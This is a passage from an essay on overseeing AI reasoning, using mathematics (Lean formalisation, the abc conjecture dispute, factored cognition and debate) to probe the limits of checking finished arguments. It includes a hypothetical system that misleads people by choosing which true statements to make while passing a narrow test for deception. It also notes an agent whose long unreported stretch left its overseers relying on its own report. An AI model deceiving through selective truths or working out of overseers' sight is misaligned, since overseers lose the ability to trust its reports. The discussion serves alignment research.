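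The mathematician William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that people are not very good at checking formal correctness but are good at sensing where a proof might be weak. The proof assistant Lean now checks formal correctness wherever someone can formalise the proof. Sensing weakness is still valuable, as Katz showed when he was not satisfied with Wiles's replies to his questions about the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

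In *The Value of Science* (1905), Poincaré compared a reader who only checks logic to someone watching chess who knows only how the pieces move. The spectator can confirm that every move is legal without understanding why the player chose it. Poincaré thought intuition supplies the missing view of the whole. But that view needs checking too, since his own intuition led him in 1889 to believe mistakenly that two curves were the same.

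### Choosing definitions

Asvin G. (2026), in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, uses a domino puzzle to show how a new concept can change a search. The problem is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two diagonally opposite corners are removed from an uncoloured eight-by-eight grid. In a version of factored cognition, each helper could try one arrangement, but a failure would reveal almost nothing about the remaining arrangements. If someone colours the grid like a chessboard, both missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement works.

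Anyone can check that proof in a minute. The hard part is thinking of the colours, which the question doesn't mention. Ten steps with a hundred options each give 10²⁰ possible paths. Asvin G. points out that ranking the options better won't help if the right one isn't among them.

Naming a concept, though, can make other reasoning much easier to check. Before the germ theory of disease, doctors had little idea why a patient failed to recover. Afterwards, they could ask separately whether a bacterium was present, whether a drug killed it in the laboratory, and whether the patient's immune response was adequate. A subject that is hard to check step by step today may just lack the right concepts.

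People can also look for definitions systematically, for example by naming a condition that many proofs repeat. A judge can then measure how much shorter the proofs become. This works less well for the domino problem, because there were no proofs to compare before someone thought of colouring.

Asvin G. thought AI systems could not yet create a concept in the middle of solving a problem. On 7 December 2026 Alpöge announced proofs of the abc conjecture and many other results in number theory, which he and a colleague had worked out with a great deal of help from Claude. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) quotes him on the search: "The key thing searched for and eventually found was the right definition". He has so far released the statements in Lean, with placeholders for the proofs, so nobody else can check the proofs yet. He does not say in his post how much of the definition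 came from Claude.

### The abc dispute

The abc conjecture also has an older proposed proof, and experts have disagreed for years about whether one of its steps follows. The conjecture is about positive whole numbers with a + b = c and no common factor. Let d be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually d is larger than c. For 8 + 9 = 17, it is 2 × 3 × 17 = 102. For 3 + 125 = 128 it is only 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. The conjecture is that for every ε > 0, only finitely many such triples satisfy

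$$c > d^{\,1+\varepsilon}.$$

In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released four long papers that derive the abc conjecture from what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory. Few people could follow them. Three months later, O'Neil (2012) argued in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that an argument becomes a proof only when its author can readily convince other mathematicians, and that convincing them is the author's job.

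Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, gives a simplified picture of the idea. Take two copies of a number system and match each x in one copy with xᴺ in the other. This respects multiplication, since (xy)ᴺ = xᴺyᴺ, but not addition. With N = 2, the sum 1 + 1 = 2 would turn into 1 + 1 = 4. If h is the logarithm of a number's size in one copy, its match in the other has size Nh. Mochizuki maintains that the two copies can share a common description in which the larger size exceeds the smaller by at most some error C. Then

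$$Nh \le h + C, \quad\text{so}\quad h \le \frac{C}{N-1}.$$

With N = 10 and C = 18, for example, h could be at most 2. In the real argument, h measures the complexity of an elliptic curve, and the bound on h leads to the abc conjecture. The argument is valid only if both sides of the inequality measure the same thing.

Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn and Jakob Stix of Goethe University Frankfurt spent several days with Mochizuki in March 2018. They then reported what Stix called a "serious, unfixable gap" between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12 of the third paper (*Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture*, Quanta Magazine, 2018). Mochizuki replied that they had conflated objects that his theory keeps distinct. A Kyoto journal published the four papers in 2021 without ending the dispute. Mochizuki's October 2025 report, *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding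 Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, still has a section on such "issues of identification".

Project LANA (2026), a group that includes Lean experts and one of Mochizuki's close colleagues, set out to write the disputed passage in Lean. From February 2025 its members met for intensive workshops, which gradually turned a vague disagreement into a precise question. Mochizuki's theory allows three kinds of "indeterminacy", or deliberate blurring, and the question is whether two routes through a certain diagram give the same result once these are taken into account. By July 2026 the group had no proof that they do, and it declined to say whether the theory is right or wrong.

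Readers interpreted even this result differently. The Columbia mathematician Peter Woit (2026), in *Various and Sundry*, concluded that the project had confirmed a gap exactly where Scholze and Stix had placed it. A commenter on the post quoted passages in which the project's members disagree with Scholze and Stix. The members accept that the argument would fail in the form Scholze and Stix gave it, but think Mochizuki meant another form, which depends on a condition that is "not manifestly false". Kirti Joshi, a mathematician at the University of Arizona, considers every assertion by Scholze and Stix on the matter false, but also considers Mochizuki's proof incomplete. He says his own work supplies a sound version.

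A debate is supposed to narrow a disagreement to one step that a judge can settle. The abc dispute has narrowed to one step, but specialists can't settle it, partly because they don't agree on what the objects in it are. In 2020 Scholze asked the Lean community to check one of his own theorems, which he still had doubts about. Johan Commelin, who later joined Project LANA, led a team that verified it with only minor corrections, although the team did not fully understand the proof. Unlike the specialists in the abc dispute, Scholze and the team could agree on what the proof's terms meant.

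Mochizuki calls the logic of his theory "rather simple" and sees Lean mainly as a way to communicate it. Lean could settle whether the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 follows from definitions that everyone accepts. But his group's code is still a skeleton, and Project LANA notes that it contains many "black boxes", or parts whose contents nobody has written out. Alpöge's proof, when it appears, won't settle whether the step is valid either, because the abc conjecture can be true even if Corollary 3.12 does not follow from Theorem 3.11.

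### Choosing and dropping directions

A judge can usually confirm that an attempt failed, but deciding what to do next is much harder. Asvin G. describes a mathematician as someone who keeps adjusting their confidence in conjectures as they see new calculations. Suppose a conjecture has a 50% chance of being true, and it passes a test that all true conjectures pass but only one in 19 false ones does. Its chance of being true rises to 95%. The judge can check the test and the arithmetic, but the one-in-19 figure is an expert's estimate. False conjectures can also pass many tests, as Ramanujan's rule for coefficients did when it passed its first 19.

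Deciding whether to abandon an approach requires a similar estimate. Suppose someone is 60% confident in an approach and it produces nothing for a year. Their confidence should fall to 43% if a workable approach has a 50% chance of succeeding within a year, and to 13% if that chance is 90%. Wiles dropped his first method in 1991 after a failure that anyone could have confirmed, but how much the failure meant was a matter of judgement, and later discoveries changed the answer.

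AI systems can avoid some of these decisions by trying many directions at once, as in the search for the two-thirds theorem. But someone still has to list the directions, and if there are thousands, even attempts that take little compute have to be limited.

### Recognising a result without steps

An overseer can ask for a proof of a theorem. When no proof is available, the overseer can look at the source's track record. If 100 unexplained claims chosen at random all turn out to be right, the source's error rate is probably below about 3%.

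That figure applies only to claims of the same kind. Ramanujan was very reliable on continued fractions but wrong about primes, and Hardy could not tell from the letter where that reliability ended. The same problem arises when an AI system judges an experiment safe without explaining why. A good record on small experiments may not carry over to large ones, where a wrong answer does the most damage.

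### Whether a statement says what people mean

Project LANA faced its own version of the statement check when it replaced one of Mochizuki's basic objects with a simpler one. Its members write that the substitute leaves out some of the original structure but the essence is "almost the same". They may well be right, but if they prove the disputed step for the substitute, someone will still have to decide whether they have proved anything about the original.

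People can break much of this work into tests. They can prove that a definition includes the examples it should and excludes those it shouldn't, or ask two groups to write definitions independently and then prove them equivalent. Such tests would have caught Alama's contradictory formalisation of Euler's formula. They help less when everyone shares the same misconception. In 1811 two mathematicians who both pictured a polyhedron as a deformed ball could have written equivalent definitions that excluded the picture frame.

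### Whether a result matters

Producing correct theorems is easy if nobody cares which ones. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, give a deliberately silly example. Start with k true statements, join them in pairs with "and", then join the results in pairs, and so on. After j rounds there are roughly

$$k^{\,2^{j}}$$

statements. Ten statements give 10³² after five rounds. Every one is true and a program could check each in an instant, but nobody would want to read them.

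Barkeshli and colleagues want machines that discover mathematics to pick out a few results as interesting and explain why. A result might be interesting because of how much it shortens other proofs. For example, a lemma that takes 200 lines to prove saves 780 lines overall if it replaces a 50-line passage with a single line in 20 places. A judge with no mathematical taste could check that figure.

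But such savings only measure a result's value for mathematics that already exists. Asvin G. argues that the best concepts also raise new questions, as the idea of a graph did when it led from the bridges of Königsberg to the study of surfaces. A result may also matter because of a connection to another result that checking either proof line by line would not reveal. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' first impressions of OpenAI's October results. In it, Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique of his in the solutions to two problems that, he wrote, "could not be farther apart".

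Value also depends on the purpose. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard congratulates Anthropic on the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because it was the last item on a 20-year-old list of 100 formalisation challenges. He also says that the proof added nothing to the mathematics.

Thurston learned that proving many correct theorems can harm a subject. He proved so many results about foliations, which divide a space into layers, that other mathematicians began to leave the field. He came to think that they had wanted his way of understanding the subject more than another list of theorems. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining how he thought.

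### What the critics of splitting say

John Wentworth, the AI safety researcher who cited Ought's relay results against factored cognition, accepts that some problems split well, as assembly lines show. But using factored cognition as the main approach to AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) means splitting the problem into parts and then splitting those parts again. Wentworth argues that just one part that people can't split would defeat the scheme. If there were 100 parts, each with an independent 98% chance of being splittable, the chance that all of them could be split would be about 13%.

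That calculation assumes that every part is necessary, but researchers can often work around an obstacle, as Wiles did when he gave up the Euler system. They can also let one worker spend as long as necessary on a difficult part. Wentworth's objection is therefore strong against a tree of people who each have 15 minutes, but weaker against agents like E2 that worked for hours. But with such agents, the overseer receives a large piece of work that nobody has checked part by part.

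Wentworth also points to companies, where dividing work among people often goes badly. Wei Dai replied that economists usually explain such inefficiency by people's conflicting interests, which copies of one person wouldn't have. Wentworth thinks copies would still struggle to tell which part of a project had caused a failure. In a very large tree, they might also pass on arguments that are catchy rather than sound. No experiment has tested a tree that large, so both are extrapolating.

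Another critic compares the mind to a meeting in which most people stay silent until someone proposes an idea they know won't work. Factored cognition is like a meeting where each person presents a report and leaves, so a warning that becomes relevant later never reaches the others. The two-thirds search fits this comparison well. The coordinator could reuse R4's failure because it was still available twelve hours later, and two referees caught a false premise because they could see parts of the proof outside their own assignments.

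In principle, a coordinator could bring back every helper at every step and ask for objections. With 1,000 helpers and 100 steps, that is 100,000 questions, which AI systems could answer cheaply. But each helper would need to know enough about the current state of the project to recognise a problem. The scheme would then depend on helpers sharing a great deal of context, which factored cognition was meant to avoid.

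Rafael Harth argues more generally in *Intuition* that some step remains undivided however finely people divide a task. In debate, the judge has to assess the last statement, and in HCH, each person has to combine the answers to sub-questions into an answer. Both steps happen inside a person's head, where most of the processing is hidden even from that person.

A step that remains after the work is divided isn't a problem if it is reliable, such as adding two small numbers. Choosing between two definitions of a polyhedron leaves a harder step. Someone can list the theorems that each definition allows and check every item, but then has to weigh the lists against each other, which is about as difficult as the original decision.

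### Certifying only the finished argument

The main defence of step-by-step oversight is that an overseer can check the argument an AI system presents without checking the search that produced it. This defence has become very strong in mathematics. Alpöge's proof passed every check although outsiders know little about how he and Claude found it. Formal checking also catches ordinary mistakes that are easy to overlook. Xena notes that a sign error has since led to the retraction of three of OpenAI's October papers, none of which came with Lean code.

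In most other fields, the finished argument contains judgements that a mathematician would have made during the search. The following argument about an AI system is an example:

1. A system deceives people if it tells them something it believes to be false.
2. In a million conversations, this system never did that.
3. So it did not deceive anyone in those conversations.

The conclusion follows, and the argument could even be written in Lean. But suppose the system repeatedly misled people by choosing which true statements to make. Its developer could insist that this isn't deception, much as Jonquières insisted that the hollow cube wasn't a polyhedron. A critic could broaden the definition of deception to cover anything that causes a false belief, but this would include a teacher whose simplified explanation confuses a pupil. Requiring an intent to cause the belief raises the question of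 what counts as an intention in a language model.

A limited judge can still see that the definition leaves something out if an opponent presents the misleading conversations, even if the judge could never have found them. Debate suits this task because it rewards someone for looking for counterexamples. But a definition may still be incomplete after a hundred attempts to find a counterexample have failed, and there is no equivalent of the kernel to confirm that it is complete.

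Mathematicians can also recover from a bad definition by waiting to see which definition leads to good theorems, as they did for most of a century with Euler's formula. People working on alignment may not have that option, because someone deciding whether to deploy an AI system can't wait that long, and the consequences of a wrong definition may appear only after deployment. Conceptual work on alignment is therefore among the hardest areas in which to rely on certifying finished arguments, although better concepts could make it easier, as they did in medicine.

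### Checking larger pieces

Overseers can also judge units between a single inference and the whole project, such as a plan, a summary of what an attempt showed, or a reason for changing course. Harth suggests that a good sub-problem has a short useful answer. The answer to "how good is this bishop move?" might be "terrible", but someone who has studied a chess position for an hour may have learned many things that don't fit in a sentence.

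Adam Topaz of Project LANA wrote a skeleton of the abc argument in Lean, which is a working example of checking in units larger than a single step. The skeleton treats whole sections of the theory as black boxes and lays out how the argument leads from them to the disputed point. This helped the two sides discuss the same question without first formalising thousands of pages. But a black box may contain an assumption of what the argument is supposed to prove, so the skeleton only shows which boxes people need to check.

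Reasons for changing direction are harder to judge. A reviewer could ask for a short note on what blocked the old approach, what the new one is expected to achieve, and what discovery would justify going back. The reviewer could then compare the predictions with what happened, which takes much less expertise than assessing the mathematics. But short notes leave out details, and the most valuable part of R4's report was a detail about negative values. A one-line summary might have omitted it and mentioned only that the construction failed.

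Reviewers of plans should also be reluctant to forbid anything. If E2 and E2-pairs had needed the coordinator's approval to depart from its mistaken advice, they might not have found the two-thirds theorem. A reviewer can usefully ask whether an attempt includes a control case or repeats an earlier failure, and leave the choice of method to the agent.

Safety often depends more on whether an agent is still working on what people asked for. E2 abandoned the method in its brief but kept the goal, and a judge who knew little about zeta functions could have confirmed this from E2's own report. But the judge would have had to trust that report, because E2 wrote almost nothing for a long stretch before it presented its result.
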